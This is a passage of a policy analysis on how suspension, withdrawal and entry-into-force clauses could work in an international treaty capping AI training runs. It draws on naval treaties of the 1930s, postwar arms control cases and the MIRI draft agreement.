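If the lead is worth 6 a period, the violator gains 57.5 from the breach. The violator loses only 49.5 even if the suspension is permanent, because suspension can remove only the 5.5 a period that the agreement was providing. Once the lead is worth more than about 5.1 a period, no length of suspension deters a breach.

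A large lead might also make the agreement less valuable to the violator. A government whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's might no longer fear its rivals' models or care whether they were restrained, in which case it would lose little or nothing if its rivals suspended their obligations.

A right to suspend deters small breaches better than it deters the decisive breach that negotiators of an AI treaty would fear most. The other parties would have to suspend their obligations before the violating state finished a forbidden training run, or before it put the new model to use. In arms control, they may have time to respond because a factory can take years to build, but a developer that already has enough chips could finish a training run before they agreed that a breach was under way.

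### What false alarms cost

Mistaken reports of a breach make long suspensions less attractive. If inspectors wrongly report a breach once for every 20 periods in which the treaty operates, and all states then suspend their obligations for one period, each state's average payoff falls from 5.5 to 5.24. With six-period suspensions, it falls to 4.23. If suspensions were permanent, the first false report would end the treaty.

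False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that expects the others to suspend the treaty by mistake has less to lose by cheating. If a false alarm occurs in one period out of 20, a cheater's loss from the threat of a one-period suspension falls from 4.95 to about 4.5, which is still enough to deter cheating. If one occurs in one period out of five, the loss falls to 3.36, and cheating becomes worthwhile. A longer suspension would restore deterrence but make each false alarm more harmful to everyone.

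In earlier work that Rosendorff and Milner discuss, Downs and Rocke (1995) similarly concluded that governments that may have to break a promise under domestic pressure choose shorter punishments and therefore cooperate less. An escape clause is meant to avoid this by distinguishing a state that openly pays to deviate from one that cheats.

A government that wants to resume training could also raise a false alarm on purpose. Requiring an independent finding would make this harder, but the time needed to investigate would add to the detection lag.

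### A rival that cheats and a rival that never joined

Suspension after a breach can end when the violator complies again or a set period expires, but suspension because a state never joined may last indefinitely, since that state may never ratify.

Showing that a state has not joined an agreement is much easier than showing that a member is cheating. Ratification is public, so other states know immediately who has not ratified, with almost no room for false alarms. But if a clause suspends a cap until a particular state ratifies, that state can keep everyone else unrestrained by doing nothing.

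Whether the outsider would want to do so depends on how it sees the race. If it benefits from the others' restraint, it faces the same choice as a state holding out against a participation threshold, and it should join unless it thinks the others will probably keep to the agreement without it. If it would rather everyone raced, perhaps because it expects to win, it wants the suspension.

Open withdrawal falls between the two cases. A departing state must normally keep restraining itself during the notice period, so it gains no secret head start. If the others suspend on the day it leaves, its payoff drops from 5.5 to zero, but again, they might not actually suspend.

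### Who gains from each clause

A government deciding whether to join will mostly see a suspension clause as insurance. Suppose a member suffers an extra loss *h* of 10 when it restrains itself and its rival does not. The member then gains 5.5 a period if the rival stays, but loses 5.5 if the rival leaves and the member is still bound by the treaty. Without a suspension clause, a government should join only if it thinks the rival is more likely to stay than to leave. With a clause that takes effect immediately, it gains 5.5 if the rival stays and zero if the rival leaves, so joining never makes it worse off than having no treaty.

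A clause that allows suspension after a breach gives the same protection only once the other parties discover the cheating, so a government that doubts the inspectors will value it less. That government will also worry about who decides that a breach has occurred, since a wrong finding could release a rival from its obligations.

The withdrawal terms a state prefers depend on how it expects the balance of power to change. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law*, in the Harvard International Law Journal, argues that a state that expects to grow stronger gives something up by accepting terms that make it hard to leave, because it could get a better deal later if it were free to go. A country that expected to overtake the leader in AI would therefore want easy withdrawal, while a leader that expected its advantage to shrink would want terms that keep the challenger in.

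Once they have joined, parties must decide how far to rely on the agreement, and Helfer's point about investment applies to that decision. A government that thinks the cap may lapse next year has good reason to keep its chips, engineers and data centres ready for a large training run. This readiness protects the government against a sudden breach, but it also lets the government cheat more quickly and makes its rivals more nervous. A clause with a narrow trigger and a short, fixed suspension would give parties less reason to maintain that readiness than one that any member could invoke at will.

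A clause that lets parties suspend their obligations if a key outsider does not join can also give them a reason to want it to stay out. A government that regrets its promise may prefer this outcome because it could escape the cap without breaching the agreement or formally withdrawing, so it would have little reason to offer the outsider good terms. Under a clause triggered by breach, the government would at least have to accuse another party of a violation before suspending its own obligations.

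If a state outside the agreement could build frontier models and wants the members to hold back, a clause that lets them suspend their obligations while it stays out gives it a reason to join. A clause triggered only by members' breaches does not, because the state can stay out and still benefit from the members' restraint for as long as they comply with each other.

Most outsiders could not build such models. In the example, such a state would gain 10 from the ten members' restraint without giving anything up, and would lose all of it during a suspension it did nothing to cause. Its membership would add nothing to the cap, so the threat of suspension cannot usefully change its behaviour.

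## What happened when treaties were relaxed or suspended because a major power was outside them?

In the 1930s Britain, the United States and Japan limited their navies while other countries kept building theirs. They agreed that each could exceed the limits if an outsider's new warships threatened its security. This "escalator" clause is the closest precedent for an AI cap that members could raise if a rival stayed out.

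### The first escalator

The Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, added limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy signed it but did not accept the new limits. According to The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the negotiators added the escalator clause as an afterthought, mainly because French and Italian rivalry in the Mediterranean was likely to threaten Britain.

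Under Article 21, a party could exceed its limits if it judged that shipbuilding by a country outside the treaty materially affected its security. It had to tell the other parties how much it would add and why, but it did not have to wait. The others could then make a proportionate increase in the same types of ship.

In July 1936 Britain used the clause as a safeguard against Mediterranean rivals, keeping 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it should have scrapped by the end of the year. This put it 27 per cent above its limit. Its main reason was that countries outside the limits had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines in Europe. Within weeks, the United States "very reluctantly" kept the same tonnage, and Japan announced that it would keep surplus destroyers and submarines. The Herald suspected that the United States and Japan were really thinking of each other.

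Britain's notice covered only destroyers, so it gave Japan no right to extra submarines. American officials suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 for itself. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that Washington accepted Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the submarines. A party could therefore exceed its limits by declaring that its security required it. This did little harm in 1936, because the ships were old and the limits expired on 31 December.

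### Larger guns for everyone

Japan had already given notice to end the Washington treaty, and it walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936 after the others refused it a fleet as large as theirs. Britain, the United States and France signed the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* without Japan that March. The treaty dropped the limits on the total size of each navy but kept limits on individual ships. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons and carry guns no larger than 14 inches.

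The gun limit would rise to 16 inches for everyone if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted the lower limit by the time the new treaty entered into force, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. This trigger did not require anyone to judge whether a power outside the treaty was dangerous.

By early 1937 Japan was the only important holdout. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain planned to tell Tokyo that Italy, Germany, the Soviet Union and others had accepted the 14-inch gun limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships. Japan still refused, and the gun limit rose, but the 35,000-ton limit on ship size did not change.

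Japan wanted larger guns itself, so the prospect of larger foreign guns did not sway it. It had 3.5 per cent of the world's industrial production and the United States had 32.2 per cent, so it could not build as many ships. Its designers were instead planning battleships that could each fight several American ones. A limit on the size of each ship would have ruled out those battleships while leaving the United States free to build more ships. A cap on the size of AI models could similarly favour a country with more chips, which could run more copies of whatever model the cap allows.

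The rule also disadvantaged the party that built first. Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937 and could not change their guns without a long delay, so its five new ships carried 14-inch guns. The United States started later and gave its next two battleships 16-inch guns.

### Suspicion in place of proof

The 1936 treaty also had a new escalator clause, Article 25, which applied if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship that exceeded the limits. A party that wanted to respond had to notify the others, explain how far it meant to exceed the limits, and consult them on keeping the departures as small as possible. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits unless they had agreed otherwise. They still had to send each other the details of each new ship before laying its keel.

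Japan ordered the battleship *Yamato* in March 1937 and laid its keel that November. The design called for 64,000 tons and 18.1-inch guns, but the navy kept it so secret that no foreign government could prove the ship existed. In February 1938 Britain, France and the United States asked Japan to promise that it was not building beyond the treaty limits. Japan refused. According to the newspaper report *Details Refused*, it replied that silence proved nothing and that a smaller naval power could not risk disclosing its plans. Japan offered to discuss the total size of navies instead. Hansard (1938), the record of debates in the British Parliament, shows that Japan also rejected talks on tonnage and gun limits.

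The agreed trigger required a forbidden ship, but Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, privately conceded that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one and that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection". He and the British acted instead on Japan's refusal to answer. Britain's public note argued that since Japan would not deny the reports, Britain had to treat them as substantially correct, according to *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from April 1938.

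Their guess was right, but it understated the truth. American naval intelligence learned the *Yamato*'s name only in late 1942, and in July 1945, three months after American aircraft sank it, still listed its guns as 16-inch, smaller than they really were.

*The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reports that Japan's ambassador in London had asked what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. British officials wanted Japan to state that it was not building oversized ships and did not intend to, disclose its maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and promise to give warning of any change. Nothing came of the inquiry, and Japan could not honestly have given the first assurance because the *Yamato* was already under construction.

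France objected to escalation because it had been unable to confirm the reports about Japan and feared the consequences in Europe if Britain and America started building larger battleships. It said it would keep to 35,000 tons unless another European power exceeded that limit. Japan, which was outside the treaty, worried the United States far more than it worried France, but once one party had given notice, the clause released all of them.

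### What the escalator preserved

After three months of talks, the three powers signed a protocol on 30 June 1938 that raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. Hull had wanted no upper limit on either. Britain had hoped for a lower tonnage limit, but according to Hansard, the navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that 45,000 was the lowest figure the three could agree on. Britain said it would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European powers would do the same.

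So the duty to consult preserved a limit that the United States had been ready to abandon. It also kept several other countries in the system, at least formally. Germany signed a parallel protocol the same day, and the Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). Italy acceded in December, as the UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936 for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1938) shows.

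Some governments broke these promises. Germany had told Britain that its battleship *Bismarck* would displace 35,000 tons, but was building it at more than 41,000. The Soviet Union laid down a battleship of nearly 60,000 tons in the same month that it accepted the 45,000-ton limit. The governments that openly invoked the escalator kept to the limits better than some that did not invoke it.

The order of events does not support the warning in The Spectator's *Japan and Bigger Battleships* that the escalator clause would itself cause a race. In that account, Britain and America would assume the worst and build larger ships, and Japan would then have to build them too, whether or not it had meant to. Japanese naval circles made a similar threat in April 1938. But Japan had begun design studies in 1934, laid down the *Yamato* five months before Britain and America gave notice, and laid down its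 sister ship *Musashi* a few days before. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that Japan's naval leaders wanted an arms race because the limits stood in their way. The parties invoked the clause after the limits had already broken down. Doing so may even have slowed the race that followed, since their new limit was 19,000 tons below the design they were responding to.

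The treaty parties could use a slow procedure because battleships took years to build. The new limit came almost eight months after Japan laid the *Yamato*'s keel, but the ship did not enter service until December 1941. One developer has built a frontier data centre in four months, and three months of consultation would take up most of that time.

The war ended what was left of the treaty. Article 24 let a party at war suspend any or all of its obligations, and Britain did so on 3 September 1939, in a note that the U.S. State Department (1939) received that day. The United States was not at war, but a month later Hull (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, suspended all its obligations because several other parties had suspended theirs. The treaty required the parties to meet after the fighting to set a date for resuming their obligations, but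 it expired at the end of 1942 and the meeting never took place.

### Suspension without a suspension clause

Since the Second World War, governments have often suspended their obligations under arms control treaties that gave them no right to do so. Of the six agreements below, only the Iran nuclear deal included a procedure for suspending obligations.

| Agreement | Step taken | Did the text provide for it? | What continued |
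|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Russia suspended in 2007 and left in 2023 | Withdrawal only | NATO parties kept to the limits until December 2023 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (1987) | The United States and Russia suspended in February 2019 | Withdrawal only | Very little, and the treaty ended six months later |
| New START (2010) | Russia suspended in February 2023 | Withdrawal only | Both sides said they kept to the limits |
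| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | Withdrawal only, with three months' notice | The treaty among all other parties |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Ukraine suspended in July 2025 | No, and withdrawal cannot take effect during a war | The ban among the remaining parties |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions in 2025 | Yes | Iran's duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

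These governments stopped treating themselves as bound even though their treaties had no clause allowing it. They therefore acted without an agreed procedure, and the other parties disputed whether the step was lawful.

### Sixteen years of waiting for Russia

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) capped the tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The parties agreed on a revised version in 1999, after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia Formally Quits Post-Cold War Arms Treaty With Europe* (2023), NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from separatist regions of Georgia and Moldova. Russia also complained that the Baltic states had joined NATO but were outside the treaty's limits.

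In December 2007 Russia unilaterally suspended the treaty and stopped sharing data about its forces. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, pointed out at the time that the treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension. The 22 NATO members in the treaty said they would not respond in kind "at this stage" and went ahead with that month's data exchange.

The United States and its allies waited four years before they stopped giving Russia data and accepting its inspectors in November 2011. They continued to apply the treaty to everyone else and to observe its limits. Russia did not return to the treaty. It left the consultative group in 2015 and completed its formal withdrawal on 7 November 2023.

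The NATO parties announced their own suspension the same day, to take effect a month later. According to RFE/RL, the alliance called it "unsustainable" for its members to abide by a treaty that Russia did not. The United States also gave a military reason, which the Arms Control Association reported: suspension would remove restrictions on planning, deployments and exercises. The United States suspended its obligations towards every other party, including its allies. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Notification in accordance with Article XXII, paragraph 3* (2023) shows that the United States also suspended a 1996 agreement on forces at the treaty area's northern and southern edges.

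The United States based its suspension on a fundamental change of circumstances, the narrow rule that Hungary had invoked unsuccessfully in the Danube case. *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension of the CFE Treaty Alongside NATO Allies* (Sullivan, 2023) cited both Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty. Because its allies agreed and Russia had left the treaty, the United States had little reason to fear a legal challenge.

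NATO's long patience required little sacrifice, because its members had far fewer weapons than the treaty allowed. This fits the theory that remaining parties suspend only when restraint becomes a burden. But NATO members waited 20 months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and then used Russia's formal exit as the occasion to suspend. Their suspension did not cause the treaty's collapse in 2023. An American official told Arms Control Today, for *Russia Formally Withdraws From CFE Treaty*, that Russia's departure changed nothing on the ground, because Russia had ignored the treaty since 2007.

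### The missiles China was free to build

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, from having ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and inspections ended in 2001. According to American officials, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile in the late 2000s, but the United States did not publicly accuse it of a violation until 2014.

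In February 2019 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, suspended its own obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia denied the breach, made accusations of its own and suspended the treaty too. No neutral body ruled on either side's claims. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty had banned.

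Russia's violation gave the United States legal grounds to suspend the INF Treaty, but the United States also had a reason to want to suspend it, because China had never been a party. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Admiral Harry Harris, told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China belonged to it. President Trump also named China when he announced in 2018 that he meant to leave. Even if Russia had destroyed its new missiles, the treaty would still have barred the United States from matching China's, which probably weakened American interest in a settlement.

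Russia promised afterwards not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did. In 2024, the United States sent a launcher for them to the Philippines, within range of China, and Russia dropped its promise in August 2025.

### Limits without inspections

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The two countries paused inspections in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them.

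On 21 February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing Western support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases. He also complained that the treaty did not cover British and French arsenals. Russia's foreign ministry said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits and continue to give notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

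The United States called the suspension legally invalid. In response, it withheld its own twice-yearly data in March, then most notifications and all inspection rights in June. It said that Russia could reverse these measures by returning to compliance, and that the United States would itself observe the limits.

Both sides had therefore stopped carrying out the duties that let each check on the other, but kept the most important duty, the limit on warheads. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded that limit by a small number for parts of 2024. It could not be sure without inspectors in Russia, but it was confident that no large increase had taken place, because satellites can see missile silos and submarines. An AI cap would hold up less well without inspections, because satellites cannot see what a data centre is training.

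The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 and the inspections never resumed. Putin had offered the previous September to observe the limits for another year if the United States did, but the two governments did not turn this into an agreement before the treaty ended. The war in Ukraine contributed more to its collapse than its exit terms did. The suspension deprived each government of information it would have had when deciding what to build next.

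### North Korea's one day of notice

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same "supreme interests" exit as the test-ban treaty, but requires only three months' notice to the other parties and the United Nations Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was resuming that withdrawal and that it would take effect the next day.

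Many governments rejected this calculation. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The treaty's parties have never settled whether North Korea is still a member, and successive conferences have avoided the decision. This uncertainty did not restrain North Korea, which promised in 2005 to return to the treaty at an early date but tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006 and has not returned.

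North Korea also breached the Non-Proliferation Treaty before leaving it. Inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium in 1992, and it expelled them at the end of 2002, before announcing its withdrawal. The withdrawal clause was meant to give the Security Council three months to respond, but North Korea had already used up that time in 1993, when it gave notice and then "paused" it.

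### Landmines and an exit closed in wartime

The Mine Ban Convention forbids anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances". A party can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over. The drafters did not want members to leave when mines would be most useful to them.

In 2005 Ukraine ratified the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined it and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. In July 2025 Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention because of Russia's invasion. Other parties objected that the convention does not permit suspension and was meant to apply in wartime. No court or committee had the power to settle the dispute. The remaining parties kept their bans.

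Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also decided that they could no longer do without mines while Russia had them. They were at peace, so they withdrew in the ordinary way, and their exits took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. The strict rule applied only to Ukraine, which had the most urgent reason to leave, and it did not stop it. The rule did make Ukraine's departure look like a violation, which may matter to a government that depends on its allies' goodwill. Ukraine can readopt the ban after the war, but it will have to clear the mines laid in the meantime.

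### Snapback

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a "snapback" procedure meant to make the threat of renewed sanctions credible. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. If any participant complained of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally veto sanctions, but under this procedure they could only veto the resolution keeping them lifted, which would help restore them.

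The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran kept complying for a year and then exceeded the limits in stages, citing a provision that let it stop meeting some or all of its commitments if the others broke theirs. The deal had allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent, but by 2021 it had reached 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. In 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback, the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, but 13 of the UN Security Council's 15 members rejected its claim, arguing that it was no longer a participant.

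Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. A resolution to continue sanctions relief won four of 15 votes in the Security Council, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China declared their return void and refused to recognise it. An automatic trigger can restore sanctions despite a veto in the Council, but it cannot make Russia or China enforce them.

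The deal collapsed because of the American exit in 2018 and Iran's response to it, not because of snapback. But snapback probably affected the timing of the final break, because the right to use it was due to expire on 18 October 2025 and the three European governments had to act before then or lose it. They had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors and resumed talks, but judged that it had not done enough. Snapback restored the sanctions but not the limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

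## What conditions do existing and proposed AI agreements contain?

Governments have negotiated one binding international treaty on AI, and it is not yet in force. The United States and China have also made a few loose arrangements with each other. Conditional caps on training exist only in researchers' drafts, which differ on who must join, what triggers a restriction and what happens to a state that leaves.

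### One ratification out of five

The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026.

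The EU is not a member of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from Council members. None of the EU's member countries has signed separately. Unless more states sign, those three will have to come from the 15 Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino would be enough, and together with the EU and Uruguay they could bring the convention into force without the United States, Britain or Japan.

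The low threshold has not brought the AI convention into force quickly. The Paris Agreement gained 60 parties in its first ten months, while the convention has gained one in two years. Signatories may see little disadvantage in waiting, because the convention gives its members no trade advantages and a government can follow its principles without ratifying.

Joining is not very demanding either. According to the Council of Europe, parties must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people enough information to challenge decisions made with AI, and tell them when they are dealing with an AI system. Each party can apply these duties to private companies directly or take other measures with the same aim. Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU will rely on its AI Act.

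The convention does not cover national defence or most research and development, and parties need not apply it to national security. A frontier training run would mostly fall within these exceptions. No country would lose its lead in AI by joining, so the convention can safely take effect without the leading powers. A party can leave on about three months' notice.

### A hotline for undefined incidents

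After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", which is President Trump's preferred name for all AI. Both sides planned another round of talks for November.

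Neither the United States nor China defined what counts as an incident or explained who would use the hotline, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Shortly before the summit, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had proposed a notification system to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. Officials and experts were worried at the time about cyberattacks, biological misuse of AI and failures of autonomous systems.

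Neither Trump nor Xi offered to limit AI development. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes Trump as wanting to leave AI "exactly where it is" and saying that China felt the same. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control. VietNamNet reports that Trump also refused to share American advances, saying the United States was far ahead.

Under a later agreement, a government that saw signs of a forbidden training run could still use such a channel to ask for an explanation before suspending its own obligations, which might prevent some false alarms. The channel would not help against a rival determined to hide a breach. When Britain, France and the United States asked Japan about its battleships in 1938, Japan refused to answer.

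### Two governments with a veto

The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still refers readers to it.

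The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some near-leading models in 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Chip clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, or two years to reach 10^24.

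An Executive Council governs the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It acts only by consensus, and it must approve any inspection of a suspected secret site. Either power could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, or a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. To compensate, the draft lets each run its own verification programme and gives both all the data the treaty's technical staff collect.

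The inspectors' power to refuse approval could also serve as a mild sanction. If China suspected the United States of cheating, Chinese inspectors could stop approving American runs above 10^22 FLOP. This would restrict the suspected violator further without releasing anyone else from their restrictions, so it would avoid the risk of several developers racing during a suspension. The sanction would have much less effect on a government that had already trained a powerful model in secret.

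Tightening the cap also needs both powers' consent, so if better algorithms weaken the cap, either power could stop the others from restoring it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that need about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. The draft bans some AI research to slow this progress. The head of the technical staff can change the limits at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both powers confirm it.

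### When would the treaty begin?

None of the fifteen articles covers entry into force, although several depend on the date it happens. Parties have 120 days from that date to register their chips and move them into monitored facilities. The draft exempts models trained before that date from the 10^24 FLOP limit and restricts only their further training, to 10^23 FLOP. Developers would therefore have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the treaty took effect.

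If negotiators did not fill this gap, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply and every negotiating state would have to consent. The commentary does say that any viable agreement needs both the United States and China. The treaty could hardly operate without them, because the Council could not make decisions and nobody could approve a medium-sized training run. In practice, the draft comes close to having a named-party threshold that requires both countries to join.

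It does not settle how many other states must join before the United States and China are bound. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years. Both would therefore want some assurance about the rest of the world, but a long list of required states would give every state on it a veto.

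The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the draft's main models, dealt with a similar problem by combining two kinds of threshold. It required ratification by three named states (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and by any 40 others, and it entered into force in 1970. France and China also had nuclear weapons, but their ratification was not required, and neither joined until 1992. If the treaty had named all five nuclear powers, its entry into force might have been delayed by more than twenty years.

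The Chemical Weapons Convention, another model, needed ratification by any 65 states to take effect. The 65th ratification set the start date at 29 April 1997, and the United States ratified four days before then. A state that stayed out would have had no seat on the convention's governing council and would have faced limits on trade in some chemicals. This suggests that a treaty can sometimes draw in a major power by setting a date to start without it. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so it had less to lose by joining than a leading AI developer would.

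| Treaty or draft | Required for entry into force | Suspension | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 ratifications, including 3 Council members | No clause | About three months' notice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and 40 others | No clause | Three months' notice, citing "supreme interests" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 ratifications | A violator can lose rights, but keeps its obligations | 90 days' notice, citing "supreme interests" |
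| MIRI draft | No rule | No clause | 12 months' notice, citing "supreme interests", and giving up AI hardware |

Taiwan would complicate any threshold based on ratification. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but China would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements, under which it accepts international inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A similar arrangement for AI would have to be ready when the treaty began, or the treaty's controls would not cover the largest source of new chips.

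Scher and colleagues also outline a staged route to the full treaty. The United States and China would start with a joint declaration and early research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between officials, disclose their most important AI systems to each other every year and give notice of major training runs. In the third, they would negotiate the cap while testing ways to check how each side uses its chips. The treaty would not take effect until the fourth. The hotline announced in September 2026 resembles a second-stage measure.

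No condition governs the move from one stage to the next, so each government can take small steps without committing itself to the cap. But when one government completes a stage, the other has no right to expect the next.

### Stopping a rival instead of suspending the cap

If another state stays out or starts racing, the MIRI draft requires its members to stop that state while still meeting their own obligations.

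The first measure against a state that withdraws is to deny it chips. Members can normally sell AI chips to each other, but the draft presumes that they will refuse sales to non-members. Sales of the machines that make chips need the Council's consensus even between members, based partly on the risk that the buyer will later withdraw. Chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can supply a state with new ones long after it leaves. The Council can also limit how many chips the world produces each year, so that no member can build up a stockpile before leaving.

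In an essay on states that refuse to join, MIRI adds bans on importing their AI services. Members would get access to shared computing for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with costs. This approach resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions and could work well against most countries because so few companies make advanced chips. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it almost impossible to produce leading hardware. The approach would be far less effective if the United States or China stayed out.

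If these measures fail, Article XII allows "protective actions" against any state, member or not, when there is credible evidence that it is developing superintelligence in breach of the limits. Except in emergencies, members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They can then sabotage computer systems, seize chips or bomb data centres. A state that does so must keep its action proportionate, explain what it is targeting and say when it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate.

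A single member can act without the Council's permission. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but since it decides by consensus, it could not condemn the United States or China without that country's agreement.

The remaining members of an agreement may lose by suspending it. Coercion avoids this problem because they can threaten the departing state's data centres while keeping their own restraint in place. But carrying out that threat against the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power, so the threat is least believable against the states whose departure would do the most damage.

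Its legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many governments would not accept that a training run amounts to one. Members could not solve this problem by agreement, because the Charter prevails over other treaties. A state outside the treaty would not have promised to refrain from retaliating.

The draft's procedures are fast by diplomatic standards. A state accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it, compared with three months for objections under the Vienna Convention. But a developer with 10,000 H100s could pass the 10^24 limit in little more than a day. A developer with 100,000 could pass it in under three hours and reach a hundred times the limit in 12 days. Inspectors would need to notice the preparations, because the training might end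 before an ordinary complaint was resolved.

MIRI concedes that members with their own computing hardware might abandon the agreement and join the race if they were not sure they could stop a rogue project. They would then be suspending their obligations without a suspension clause, as governments did in the arms control cases. Unlike the naval treaty of 1936, the draft does not require members to consult in that situation. It also sets no new upper limit and has no procedure for resuming obligations.

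### The price of leaving

Under Article XV, a party can leave the MIRI agreement if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, it must remove every large group of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment from its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it can still face protective actions.

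These terms are meant to ensure that a country gains nothing by leaving the agreement in order to race. They would require the United States to give up nearly all of its AI industry's hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate elsewhere that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if existing chips and their supply chain were gone. A government that wanted to develop superintelligence would not accept this willingly. It would more likely keep its chips and defy the other members, as North Korea kept its nuclear programme when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

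A state that withdraws with proper notice normally breaks no rule, so the others have no breach to respond to. Under this draft's clause, however, a departing state that refused to dismantle its data centres would violate the treaty while it was still a party. If the violation were serious enough, the others could invoke Article 60 of the Vienna Convention to suspend their own obligations without waiting for the 12 months to end.

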